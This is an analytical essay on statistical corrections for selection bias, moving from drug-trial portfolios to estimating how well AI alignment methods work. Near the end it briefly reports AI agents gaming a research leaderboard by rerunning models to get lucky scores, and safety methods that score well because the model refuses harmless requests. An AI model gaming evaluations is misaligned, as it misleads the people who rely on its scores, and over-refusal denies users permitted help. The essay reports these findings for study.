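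Companies calculated such probabilities before, but Qu and colleagues point out that statisticians often centred their estimates on the early result. This accounts for chance error in the small study but ignores that the company picked the compound because it looked good. In the arthritis example, this method would give 82% instead of 56%.

Even the corrected range is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats η and σ as known. In practice somebody has to estimate them.

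### Estimating the effect distribution

Early results in a portfolio vary more than the true effects do, because each result includes chance error. To estimate σ, a statistician has to remove that extra variation. Suppose the early results for one disease have a standard deviation of 0.17 and a typical standard error of 0.10. The variance of the results is 0.029, and chance accounts for 0.010 of it. The remaining 0.019 reflects real differences, and its square root gives a σ of about 0.14.

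Qu and colleagues do this with a hierarchical model, which has one layer for the compounds and another for the studies of each compound. The model uses each study's standard error, so a precise study counts for more than a noisy one. They suggest starting with very vague priors for η and σ², so that the data determine the answer, and fitting the model with standard software. The company should update the estimates as new studies come in.

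They insist on including both negative and positive studies, and both early and late trials. If a company collects only successes, its estimate of η will be too high, and the formula will pull new results towards an unrealistically high average. In the arthritis example, raising η from 0.244 to 0.35 without changing σ would raise the adjusted estimate from 0.41 to 0.45, removing about half the discount.

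The company also has to decide which compounds are comparable. For a drug in a familiar class, Qu and colleagues recommend using data from the same class or a similar one. If the drug acts on a new target and has no comparable class, they suggest treating it as a draw from the existing classes of treatment for the disease, for example by using the average effect of each class as one data point. They also want the company to settle the prior before seeing the small study's results. Otherwise, someone who already likes the drug could choose comparisons that keep the discount small.

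The basic model assumes that a compound has the same true effect in every study. Anifrolumab is a warning against that, since its two phase 3 trials gave quite different answers even after the investigators relaxed the painkiller rule. Qu and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which each study has its own true effect, scattered around the compound's average. If the variance of that scatter is σ_B², the derivation above gives a smaller fraction:

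σ²/(σ² + σ_B² + σ_S²)

The discount is then larger, because an early result can be high for an additional reason that may not recur. It stays large even if the small study has thousands of patients, because adding patients reduces σ_S but not σ_B.

Estimating σ_B takes several studies of the same compound, but many compounds have only one small study. *Combined assessment of early and late-phase outcomes in orphan drug development*, a paper on trials for rare diseases, points out that two studies, one early and one late, are too few to estimate the variation between studies properly. Its method therefore allows for the variation without estimating it.

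### Tests on diabetes and arthritis drugs

Qu and colleagues tried their correction on two groups of drugs that had already been through a large study, so they could check whether the adjusted early results were closer to the later ones.

One group consisted of five incretins, diabetes drugs that act like gut hormones and also cause weight loss. The small study was an early trial of increasing doses, the large study was a phase 2 trial, and the outcome was the change in body weight after four weeks. All the trials enrolled similar patients with type 2 diabetes. Most of the data were confidential, so Qu and colleagues removed the compound names and the numbers on the axes of their plot.

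For four of the five compounds, the adjusted estimate was closer to the later result than the raw estimate was. The correction was largest for a compound with a large early effect and a noisy early trial, as the formula implies. It increased the predicted weight loss for the two compounds with below-average early results. One of these had shown almost no weight loss in its early trial, but the company developed it further, perhaps because it was judging the drug on blood sugar.

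This is weak evidence, because a correction that was as likely to make an estimate worse as better would still improve at least four out of five estimates about 19% of the time. Qu and colleagues also say they fitted the effect distribution with all available information, which may include the phase 2 results they then tried to predict. The axes have no numbers, so nobody else can check how large the improvements were.

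The arthritis data are more informative. The small study was a phase 2 trial, and the large study was a phase 3 trial. The outcome was ACR20 at 12 weeks. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* defines ACR20 as a drop of at least 20% in both the number of tender joints and the number of swollen joints, plus an improvement of at least 20% on three of five other measures, such as pain. Qu and colleagues used only placebo-controlled trials in which most patients had not responded well enough to methotrexate, the usual first treatment.

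They found 48 suitable phase 2 trials and used them to estimate the effect distribution given above. They could match 14 of these to a total of 15 phase 3 trials. The matched trials covered nine compounds and 24 combinations of compound and dose.

Most effects were smaller in phase 3 than in phase 2. The effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.75 in phase 2 and from 0.2 to 0.4 in phase 3. Qu and colleagues report that the adjusted estimates were closer to the phase 3 results. They show this in a plot but don't give the average error before and after the correction.

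The 24 points on the plot represent fewer than 24 independent tests. Different doses of one compound usually share a placebo group, and if the compound works well at one dose, it probably works at a similar dose. The number of compounds, nine, is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

The 14 matched trials were also among the 48 used to estimate the effect distribution. This overlap is a flaw, but probably a small one, because dropping a single trial would move the mean by only about 0.01, even if its result was 0.75. More importantly, the fit did not use the phase 3 results that the correction was meant to predict.

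A bigger problem is that the test was too easy. All the phase 3 effects were between 0.2 and 0.4, so someone who ignored phase 2 and predicted 0.3 for every drug would never have been wrong by more than 0.1. Almost any rule that pulled extreme results towards the middle would have seemed accurate. To show that this particular formula is useful, Qu and colleagues needed to compare its errors with those of a simpler rule.

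The formula also seems to have corrected the strongest results too little. With a standard error of 0.10, it reduces a phase 2 effect of 0.75 to 0.58, well above anything in phase 3. Reducing it to 0.4 would require a standard error of about 0.21, which, with response rates that far apart, would mean a trial with around five patients in each group.

A likely explanation is that the σ of 0.14 is too large. The 48 trials differed in their patients, doses and hospitals as well as in the compounds they tested. If Qu and colleagues used the basic model for this fit, as the single value of σ suggests, it would have counted much of that variation as real differences between compounds. If half of the variance was instead between studies of the same compound, the extended formula would turn 0.50 into 0.33 and 0.75 into 0.41, which fits the phase 3 range much better. That split is a guess, but the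 example shows how much the correction can depend on a quantity that is hard to estimate.

The data support discounting early results, and discounting noisy, extreme ones the most, but they don't establish that the formula gets the size of the discount right.

### Flat discounts

Drug companies had simpler corrections before this one. Kirby, Burke and colleagues (2012), in *Discounting phase 2 results when planning phase 3 clinical trials*, considered multiplying the phase 2 effect by a fixed factor or subtracting a fixed amount from it. They wanted to account for selection bias and for the chance that the drug really works less well in phase 3 patients, who are usually more varied than phase 2 patients.

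*Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) describes the well-known corrections. Kirby and colleagues suggested keeping 90% of the phase 2 effect if the drug is expected to work equally well in phase 2 and phase 3 patients. If the company expects only 80% of the benefit in phase 3 patients, they suggested keeping 90% of that, or 72% of the phase 2 effect. Wang and colleagues suggested planning with the phase 2 effect minus one or two standard errors.

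*Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions* (Wiklund and Burman, 2021) gives a related rule for when small true effects are common and larger ones are increasingly rare. The rule subtracts from the observed effect the squared standard error divided by the average true effect.

The table compares the rules, using 0.244 as the average effect and 0.14 as the standard deviation.

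| Early result | Standard error | Adjusted estimate | Keep 90% | Subtract one standard error | Subtract two standard errors | Squared error over average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The drug in the last row had an early result that was about average. Subtracting two standard errors reduces its estimated effect to 0.04, while the adjusted estimate stays at 0.24 because an average result gives no reason to suspect luck. Keeping 90% of the early result does not account for trial size, so 0.50 becomes 0.45 whether the trial had 40 patients in each group or 150.

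Subtracting standard errors accounts for noise but not for how well other drugs have worked. The result is more a cautious planning figure than a best guess. Caution can be sensible, because a phase 3 trial that is too small may waste everything the company has spent on it.

Erdmann and colleagues therefore choose the discount, the threshold for going ahead and the sizes of both trials together, to maximise the company's expected gain. In their cancer examples, programmes that planned phase 3 with a discounted effect generally did better than those that used the raw one. The best discount varied with the costs and the likely revenue, and they found no single design that suited every programme. They also cite De Martini's recommendation that phase 2 trials be at least two thirds of the ideal size of phase 3, although in practice the average is about a quarter.

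Statisticians have continued to propose alternatives. *Selection bias for treatments with positive Phase 2 results* (Kirby, Li and Chuang-Stein, 2020) reviews several corrections and adds three new ones. *A class of computational methods to reduce selection bias* (Zhan, 2024) offers methods that can work from summary results, for trials that compare several treatment groups.

### Tweedie's formula

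Qu and colleagues' correction is closely related to a result that the statistician Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie. Bradley Efron brought it to wider attention in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). He was interested in problems with very many estimates, where the few largest are likely to be much too high.

Tweedie's formula corrects an estimate x using m(x), the density of all the observed results:

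adjusted estimate = x + (standard error)² × slope of log m(x)

If a histogram of early results has a peak near the average and a long tail to the right, its slope is negative in the tail, so Tweedie's formula lowers the estimate for a result there. It should be lowered because there are more mediocre compounds that could have been lucky than excellent ones that could have been unlucky. If the histogram is a normal curve with mean η and variance σ² + σ_S², the slope of its logarithm at s is −(s − η)/(σ² + σ_S²). Substituting this slope into Tweedie's formula gives exactly the adjusted estimate of Qu and colleagues.

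The formula is attractive because a statistician can use it without assuming any shape for the effect distribution. The normal model is more rigid because, as *Large-Scale Estimation under Unknown Heteroskedasticity* (2025) points out, it applies equal shrinkage to all units with the same number of observations. A drug far ahead of the others therefore loses the same share of its lead as one slightly ahead, even if the rest of the data suggest that a few drugs really are exceptional.

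The usual way of applying Tweedie's formula requires every estimate to have the same standard error. A result of 0.50 from a trial with 40 patients per group needs a different correction from the same result in a trial with 150 per group, but a single histogram can't distinguish them. Trials in a drug portfolio vary widely in size, so Qu and colleagues decided against the formula.

*Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (Zhao and Sugasawa, 2026) has since removed this restriction. Its method uses the joint density of the results and their estimated variances, so it can treat a noisy result differently from a precise one. The statistician has to estimate this two-dimensional density and its slopes, which is practical with thousands of genes, but 48 arthritis trials would leave most of the surface with almost no data.

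Tweedie's formula can be unreliable for small portfolios even when the standard errors are equal. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the formula is exact for the true density, but that Bayesian estimates may lose their good properties when a statistician substitutes an estimated density. With few results, the estimated curve is bumpy, and its slope can change sharply between neighbouring values. The formula may then rank a drug with a better early result below one with a worse result, even though both trials were equally precise. The normal model can't reverse the order of equally precise results, and it needs only two numbers to describe the whole portfolio.

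## When the correction survives selection

The formula from Qu and colleagues corrects for selection but has no term describing it, so it gives the same answer whether the company tested one compound or picked the best of fifty. Their short proof that the adjusted estimate is unbiased is correct but too weak to justify the correction. A stronger argument justifies it under four conditions.

### The published argument

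If we average the adjusted estimate, E(L | S), over every result the small study might give, we get the plain average of the large study:

E( E(L | S) ) = E(L) = η

So if a company tested every compound in its portfolio and adjusted every result, the adjusted estimates would average η, the mean true effect.

The raw results also average η across the portfolio, because each is right on average for its own compound, as Qu and colleagues point out in their discussion. Even ignoring the trials and predicting 0.244 for every arthritis drug would give the right average. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the adjusted estimate. It also applies to the whole portfolio, while companies run large studies only on the compounds that did well.

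### Averages among the selected compounds

Suppose the company decides whether to go ahead by looking only at the early result, s. Write m(s) for the adjusted estimate, which is the average true effect of all compounds with that result. Then:

E(θ | s, selected) = E(θ | s) = m(s)

E(θ − m(s) | selected) = 0

The first line holds because anyone who knows s learns nothing more about the true effect from hearing that the company went ahead. The second line averages the first over all the selected results. It holds for any threshold, even one that the company changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to how well the compounds work.

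The raw result does worse. Among the selected compounds it overstates the true effect by the average discount:

E(s − θ | selected) = σ_S²/(σ² + σ_S²) × (average selected result − η)

This is above zero whenever the selected results are better than average.

Suppose every phase 2 trial in the arthritis portfolio has a standard error of 0.10 and the company goes ahead with any drug that scores at least 0.40. About 18% of drugs would pass. Their phase 2 results would average 0.49, while their true effects and adjusted estimates would both average 0.41.

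Qu and colleagues do say that selection biases the raw result, but they show it by comparing the average selected result, 0.49, with η, 0.244. This overstates the bias, because the selected drugs really are better than average and their results would exceed η even if the trials had no error. The bias is the gap between 0.49 and the selected drugs' average true effect, 0.41.

The same proof works for probabilities. If the company calculates each selected drug's chance of reaching some target in phase 3, those chances will average out to the share of drugs that reach it.

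Bias in selected raw results is a general problem. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that, among statistically significant results, the overstatement as a proportion of the true effect is larger when a study has less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting the effect. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) cites an example from genetics, a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. In 24 of the 25 cases, the first positive report gave a higher estimate than the combined estimate from the remaining studies.

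The raw result is unbiased over repeated trials of the same drug but biased over different drugs with the same score. If a company could keep repeating the phase 2 trial of a drug with a true effect of 0.50, the raw results would average 0.50 and the adjusted estimates only 0.41. But among all the drugs in the portfolio that scored 0.50 in a single trial, the true effects average 0.41. A company knows the score and wants to know the effect, so it needs the average over drugs with the same score.

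### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the company uses the right effect distribution and an accurate error model for the number it reports, that it selects on that number alone, and that the true effect is the same in both studies.

An error in the assumed effect distribution can average out over the whole portfolio and still bias the estimates for the selected drugs. Suppose the company thinks σ is 0.20 when it is 0.14. The formula then keeps 80% of each drug's lead over the average when it should keep 66%. Over the whole portfolio the errors cancel, because the formula also leaves the below-average drugs too low. But for the drugs that scored at least 0.40, the adjusted estimates are about 3 points too high on average.

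Yekutieli simulated a more extreme case. He generated 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, added noise to each, and selected the 932 most striking results. He calculated 95% intervals, ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With a prior that matched the true distribution of effects, the intervals contained 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, which treats every possible effect as equally plausible, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

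The effect distribution doesn't have to be normal. Qu and colleagues mention a mixture of compounds that do little and compounds that work. The proof is the same for a mixture, but the adjusted estimate is no longer a linear function of the early result. A company that used the normal formula would misestimate the effects of some of its selected compounds.

The error model describes how the reported number varies around the truth. Suppose a laboratory trains a model five times with the same alignment method and reports only the best run. If chance varies the runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the best of five will be 4.7 points too high on average. The formula treats the reported number as a single ordinary run. If the true effects of different methods also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the formula removes only half of the excess, so the adjusted estimates are still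 2.3 points too high on average. A standard error that is too small causes a similar problem, because the formula then gives too much weight to the reported result.

A statistician can repair this only if the laboratory discloses that it picked the best of five runs. The best of five runs has a known distribution around the true effect, and using that distribution in place of the normal curve makes the proof valid again.

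The correction can fail when the company selects on private information about the true effect as well as the reported number. Suppose a drug scored 0.50 in its published phase 2 trial, so the adjusted estimate is 0.41. The company has also run an unpublished trial of the same size, and it goes ahead only if the drug scored above 0.41 there. Among drugs with the same published score, those that go ahead have an average true effect of 0.45, so an outsider who applies the formula to the published score is too pessimistic. If the company instead sells the drugs that did badly in the unpublished trial, a buyer who sees only the published score will be too optimistic, expecting a true effect of 0.41 when the average is 0.37.

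*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) works through a subtler case, in which the private information affects the selection rule. An investigator collects five observations and stops if their average is above a threshold. Otherwise she collects five more. In the simulated example, the first five averaged 0.77, so she collected five more, and all ten averaged 0.88. The usual Bayesian estimate was 0.89, the same as for a colleague who had always planned to collect ten.

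Suppose she knows something about the treatment and tends to set her threshold about half a point below its true effect. Since she continued after an average of 0.77, her threshold was at least that high, so the true effect is probably at least 1.27. Kristensen and Parner's estimate rises to 1.62, closer to the simulation's true value of 2. One simulated dataset can't show how much the change improves estimates in general, though. More generally, they argue that an analyst can ignore the stopping rule only if the threshold is independent of the true effect.

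The last condition is that the true effect stays the same between the studies. The proof shows that m(s) is right on average for the effect the small study measured. If the effect in the large study is on average half as big, the best prediction for our arthritis drug falls from 0.41 to about 0.21, and the formula gives no sign of this. Random variation between studies is less harmful. If the effect varies between the small and large studies but is the same on average, the prediction is still unbiased, though individual results will be more spread out around it.

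### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out how strange this looks in classical statistics. Classical, or frequentist, statisticians judge an estimate by how it would perform if researchers repeated the study many times with the true effect held fixed. By that standard, the correction for a winning compound should depend on how many others were tested. But a Bayesian has already used the winner's score to update the prior, so learning that it was the highest changes nothing, and Dawid wrote that "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid."

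The puzzle is clearest when the prior is very wide, because the Bayesian estimate is then almost the same as the raw result, which everyone agrees is misleading after selection. It is hard to see why a Bayesian should be able to trust a number that would mislead a classical statistician.

Dawid answered that the prior is at fault. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain this with an example of his. A researcher measures an effect with a standard error of 1 and reports the result only if it is positive. Her prior for the effect is normal with mean zero and standard deviation λ, so her estimate is λ²/(1 + λ²) times the result. She therefore halves the result if λ is 1 but keeps 99% of it if λ is 10.

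A λ of 10 implies that only about 8% of true effects are within one standard error of zero. For effects much larger than that, a positive result doesn't depend on luck, so the selection rule makes little difference. The prior is wide enough to look uninformative, but it builds in the strong assumption that selection hardly matters. If most effects are small, that assumption is false and the estimates are too high. In a comment on Senn's (2013) blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid warned that selecting what to estimate after seeing the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the choice of prior.

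This rules out treating a vague prior on a single alignment method's effect as a neutral default. It doesn't rule out the vague priors that Qu and colleagues recommend, because those are on the mean and variance of effects across the whole portfolio of methods, and with dozens of results the data largely determine both.

### What the losing compounds reveal

Senn, who works on drug trials, tested the paradox with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (2008). He gave the true effects a standard deviation of 1 and each result a standard error of 2, so the formula should keep a fifth of any lead. He then compared 500 randomly chosen compounds with 500 that had each scored highest in a group of ten. For each extra point of score, the true effect rose by 0.19 among the random compounds and 0.20 among the winners, and the two lines nearly coincided. A winner and a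 randomly chosen compound with the same score had the same expected effect.

The correction survives selection because the simulated statistician knows the effect distribution exactly. Senn compares this to having already measured thousands of treatments with enormous samples, so the scores of the nine losing compounds add nothing. Real statisticians know much less. Senn's earlier post, *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), describes a normal prior for the effects of drugs on blood pressure. He estimates that someone would need to know dozens, and perhaps thousands, of true effects to learn as much about their distribution as that prior assumes. Qu and colleagues had 48 arthritis trials, which gave estimates with chance error rather than true effects.

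Senn answers the paradox with a hierarchical model, in which similar compounds belong to a class whose average effect is uncertain. The losers' scores now matter because they help estimate that average.

Senn illustrates this with a winner that scored 3 while the others in its class averaged 1. The overall average effect is 0, true effects have a variance of 1, and the error variance is 0.5. If the statistician ignores the class, the estimate for the winner is 2. If not, it depends on how much of the variation in true effects lies within a class and how much between classes. For a class of ten compounds, Senn's formula gives these values:

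| Share of variation within a class | Estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 |

When the share is 0, all the compounds in the class are equally good and the winner's lead is pure luck. When the share is 0.75, the winner's lead is mostly real, and the losers' average of 1 suggests the class is better than most, so the estimate is slightly higher than it would be without the class.

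This is Senn's warning about the prior. The same ten scores can support an estimate of 1.1 or 2.1, depending on a quantity that did not matter when the company had tested only one compound. The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of the variation within the class, but a statistician with only one class has to use judgement to estimate how much classes differ from each other.

Even in the hierarchical model, a statistician who uses all ten scores learns nothing more from knowing that the winner won. Someone who sees only the winner's score does learn something from the win, because the other nine scores must have been lower. The class is therefore probably weaker than the same score from a randomly chosen compound would suggest. In Senn's simulation of this case, winners and random compounds no longer fell on the same line.

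This argument applies more directly to alignment methods than the other arguments about selection do, because many alignment methods are variations on one idea. A laboratory that tries ten variants and wants to predict how the best one will perform should include all ten scores in the predictive model.

### Retesting until something passes

Dawid's argument fails when researchers test the same compound repeatedly and report only a success. Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, show how much difference this makes. Suppose a statistician sees trials of a drug only when at most one patient has an adverse reaction. Today's trial had 20 patients and one reaction.

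If each trial tested a different dose with its own reaction rate, the trials that never reached the statistician provide no information about this dose. Starting from a prior in which every rate is equally likely, one reaction among 20 patients gives a 95% interval of 1% to 24% for the dose's reaction rate, the same as without selection. But if all the trials tested the same dose, the scientist may have repeated the trial any number of times until one had this few reactions. The interval is then 6% to 98%, so the result is hardly reassuring.

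Yekutieli calls the true effect "random" in the case with different doses and "fixed" in the case with a single dose. García Rasines's lecture notes in *Selective Inference* give a recipe for each. For a random effect, you draw a new true effect and a new result together, and keep drawing pairs until a result passes. For a fixed effect, you draw the true effect once, then keep drawing results for it until one passes.

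In the random case, passing is evidence of quality, because good compounds pass more often than bad ones. In the fixed case every compound passes eventually, so passing is no evidence at all, and a barely adequate compound needs a lucky result to get through. The statistician has to divide by the probability of passing:

random: posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

fixed: posterior ∝ prior × likelihood / P(passing | θ)

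Here the likelihood is the probability of the observed result for each possible true effect. The division gives more weight to small true effects because they rarely pass.

For an arthritis drug that scored 0.50, the division lowers the estimate from 0.41 to 0.31 if the company would have repeated the trial until the drug scored at least 0.40 and reported only the last trial.

Statisticians disagree about which case describes a drug portfolio. Yekutieli argues that the compounds in Senn's example are fixed, because each has a single true effect. With two compounds scoring 0 and 2, treating them as fixed reduces the estimate for the better one from 0.40 to 0.16. But his calculation assumes that the company tests the same two compounds repeatedly until this one wins. A company that instead tests each compound once discards the poor ones along with their results, which is the random case in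 García Rasines's recipe. Yekutieli says that the classification depends on the context, and Mandel and Rinott's distinction between new effects and repeated ones seems the better guide.

By that standard, a set of different alignment methods, each tested once, is the random case, and the ordinary formula applies. Rerunning one method with new random seeds until the score looks good is the fixed case. A researcher who kept all of those runs can avoid the problem by combining them, which Mandel and Rinott call the best honest option.

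### Harville's objection

Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, rejects the conventional view that Bayesians need not adjust for selection. He proposes basing inference on the distribution of the data conditional on selection. This changes the likelihood, which he shows has the same effect as changing the prior. In Rasines and Young's formulation, the new prior is the old one divided by the probability of selection, so the calculation matches the one for fixed effects.

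Rasines and Young recommend this adjustment for general use, partly because researchers often can't tell which case they are in. They also worry about accuracy for particular true effects. When they simulated 90% intervals and kept only those from positive results, the unadjusted intervals were badly wrong for small or negative effects, even when those effects had a reasonable chance of being selected.

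The arthritis portfolio has the same problem. A drug with a true effect of 0.20 has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 0.40. When it does, its adjusted estimate averages 0.37, far above its true effect. A drug with a true effect of 0.60 nearly always reaches 0.40, and its adjusted estimate averages 0.48, which is too low. The proof shows only that these errors cancel across the selected drugs as a group.

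The group average is usually what matters to someone choosing among many methods, because nobody knows in advance which method has which true effect, so Harville's adjustment would be a mistake if each method had one test. In the arthritis example, it would lower the prediction from 0.41 to 0.31, and a company that relied on the lower figure might abandon drugs worth developing.

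## Collecting results and fitting the effect distribution

The correction is only as good as the effect distribution it uses. Qu and colleagues estimated theirs from 48 arthritis trials that all reported the same outcome at the same week. Alignment researchers use different benchmarks, models and definitions of success, so anyone fitting a distribution to these researchers' results must first put them on one scale.

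The data set should have one row for each test of a method, including tests where the method failed. Each row should list the scores with and without the method, the number of test questions, the number of training runs, the base model and the kind of method.

### Points, odds or share of the gap

Suppose one method raises a model's share of honest answers from 60% to 75%, and another raises a different model's share from 90% to 95%. Which method worked better depends on the measure. The odds are the number of honest answers for each dishonest one, so 75% means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before, and the log-odds ratio is its natural logarithm. The standard errors in brackets assume 200 test questions for each score.

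| Measure | 60% to 75% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 15 points (4.6) | 5 points (2.6) |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Log-odds ratio | 0.69 (0.22) | 0.75 (0.40) |
| Closed fraction | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.19) |

The first method looks three times as good in points, about equal in odds, and worse by closed fraction.

Points are the easiest unit to understand, but a model that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 of them. If the data set mixes high and low starting scores, the effects in points will vary partly because the starting scores do. The fit will treat that variation as real differences between methods, so σ will be too large and the correction too small.

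The closed fraction accounts for how much room a model has left to improve, but it can't go above 1, while a drop from 90% to 80% counts as −1 and a drop from 90% to 50% counts as −4. A few harmful methods could therefore dominate both the mean and the spread.

Log-odds ratios have no ceiling and are symmetric for gains and losses. They are also approximately normal when there are enough questions, and Qu and colleagues include them among the measures their model can handle. Their main drawback is that few people can picture a log-odds ratio of 0.7. They are also undefined when a model scores 0% or 100%, which statisticians usually fix by adding half an answer to each count. Log-odds ratios are probably the best default for fitting the distribution. The choice matters less when failures are rare, because halving a failure rate of 2% gives a closed fraction of 0.5 and an odds ratio of 2.02,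 which amount to nearly the same improvement.

No measure works well when scores are near the top or bottom of its range. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it. They wanted to leave room for improvement, and they suspected that a score near zero might mean the model lacked the ability to do the task.

But their own ranking score, the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, would be a poor choice for the data set. In one restricted search on sycophancy, the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.1% on another, and scored 4.5% overall. A method that does harm on one benchmark scores zero overall, the same as a method that does nothing. Averaging the log-odds ratios across benchmarks would distinguish the two.

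### Chance in the questions and in the training

A model's score would change somewhat with a different set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 points for a score of 60% on 200 questions.

This standard error is too small if the questions come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once he allowed for the grouping. Safety benchmarks that fill one template with many names or topics have the same problem. To account for it, Chen and colleagues counted the underlying scenarios when they checked whether a benchmark was big enough.

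The usual calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the scores before and after training as unrelated. Both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which gives

SE² = SE_before² + SE_after² − 2 × correlation × SE_before × SE_after

For the method that went from 60% to 75%, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.3. Accounting for the correlation requires no extra testing, but someone working from published averages can do it only if the paper gives the correlation or the individual answers.

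A model may also answer the same question differently each time. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller shows that two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and that more answers can reduce it by two thirds at most. He advises against removing this randomness by lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how much its word choice varies. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and in one of his examples it triples the part of the variance that extra answers can't remove.

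All these formulas rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and cites a tool-use benchmark with only 20. If a model gets all 20 right, the formula absurdly gives a standard error of zero. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks had about 200 questions on average and could have as few as 25, so this is a practical concern for alignment data.

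Even a perfect calculation over questions leaves out the differences between training runs with different random seeds. If the researcher trains the method several times and tests every copy on the same questions, the variance is roughly

σ_S² = question variance + seed variance / number of training runs

Suppose the question error is 3.3 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points. The standard error is then 5.2 points for one training run and 4.0 for three. If true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct formula keeps 48% of a method's lead over the average after one run. Counting only the question error would keep 70%.

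Three runs improve an average but are too few to measure the seed variance. The 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. If ten methods each have three runs and seem about equally variable, pooling them narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimate. The comparison model may also need several runs. Fine-tuning an existing model provides a fixed starting point, but training both models from scratch, as Tice and colleagues did, introduces seed noise in both.

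Published papers rarely give all of this. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were still noticeably absent from ordinary question-and-answer tests. Where error bars do appear, they often reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, as Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals do. Chen and colleagues trained each human-written idea with three seeds, but their agents submitted one trained model per attempt. In 26 of the 39 methods they flagged for cheating, agents reran the same model to try to get a better score by chance. One of these methods reached the top three on the leaderboard.

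According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which kind of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. With five training runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so anyone copying numbers into a data set should check which one was reported.

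### Differences between model families

A method may also work well on a Qwen model and badly on a Llama model of the same size. Adding questions or seeds would not remove this difference, because the true effects differ. It corresponds to the between-study term in the drug model, σ_B², with each model family treated as a study.

Suppose that, in log-odds, the standard deviation is 0.5 between methods and 0.4 between families for the same method, and the standard error of a test is 0.3. The formula then keeps 50% of a method's lead, compared with 74% if the family term is left out. Running the test three times on the same family, with fresh questions and seeds, raises the 50% only to 57%, while testing once on each of three families raises it to 75%.

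This assumes that the large model comes from a family the researcher has not tried. If the small and large models come from the same family, the family's response to the method may carry over. If it does, it counts as signal, and the formula keeps 82% of the lead. A company with its own small models can use this higher figure, but an outsider who tests a method on open models, hoping that a company will adopt it, should use the lower one.

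The fit can separate the two variances only if the data include some methods tested on several model families. If each method appears with only one model, the estimate of σ² is the sum of both variances. In this example, the fit would then keep 82% of the lead when the correct share is 50%. The arthritis estimate may have had the same problem.

Chen and colleagues' large collection doesn't help estimate σ_B, because they used only one small model for each failure. They also chose the model with the most room to improve among those that met their criteria. A model can have a low starting score partly by bad luck, and part of its later improvement is then regression to the mean. With several benchmarks of about 200 questions, this effect is probably small, and measuring the starting score again on fresh questions would remove it. A better source for σ_B would be a small grid of experiments,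 such as six methods each tested on the same four families. Papers that repeat an experiment on a second or third model are useful, but we can learn very little about the typical spread from one method tested on two models.

### Which methods belong together

Methods can share a distribution if a knowledgeable person who hadn't seen their scores would have no strong reason to expect one to do better than another. In practice, they should target the same kind of failure, act at a similar stage of training, and have had a similar amount of tuning, because a first attempt at an idea isn't comparable with the best of a hundred variants.

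The methods should also have faced similar checks, because a model can look safer just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. If a collection mixed papers with and without such a check, the spread of effects would partly reflect that difference.

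A dataset can contain less information than its number of rows suggests. Chen and colleagues classified 1,601 methods, but 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents could also see the leaderboard and extend each other's code. Results from hundreds of variations on one idea give a good estimate of how much the variations differ, but are little help in predicting how a different idea would do.

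The same study contains a smaller collection that is closer to a drug portfolio. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers for 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and tested them all. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so they couldn't try variants until one scored well by chance. Thirty ideas are still too few to fit a separate distribution for each failure.

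For a new kind of method, a researcher can follow Qu and colleagues' advice on drugs with new targets, which means that the prior has to include the variation between classes of method as well as within them. Suppose the average effect over all classes is 0.3 in log-odds, class averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and methods within a class have a standard deviation of 0.4. A method then scores 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. The adjusted estimate depends on where the method came from:

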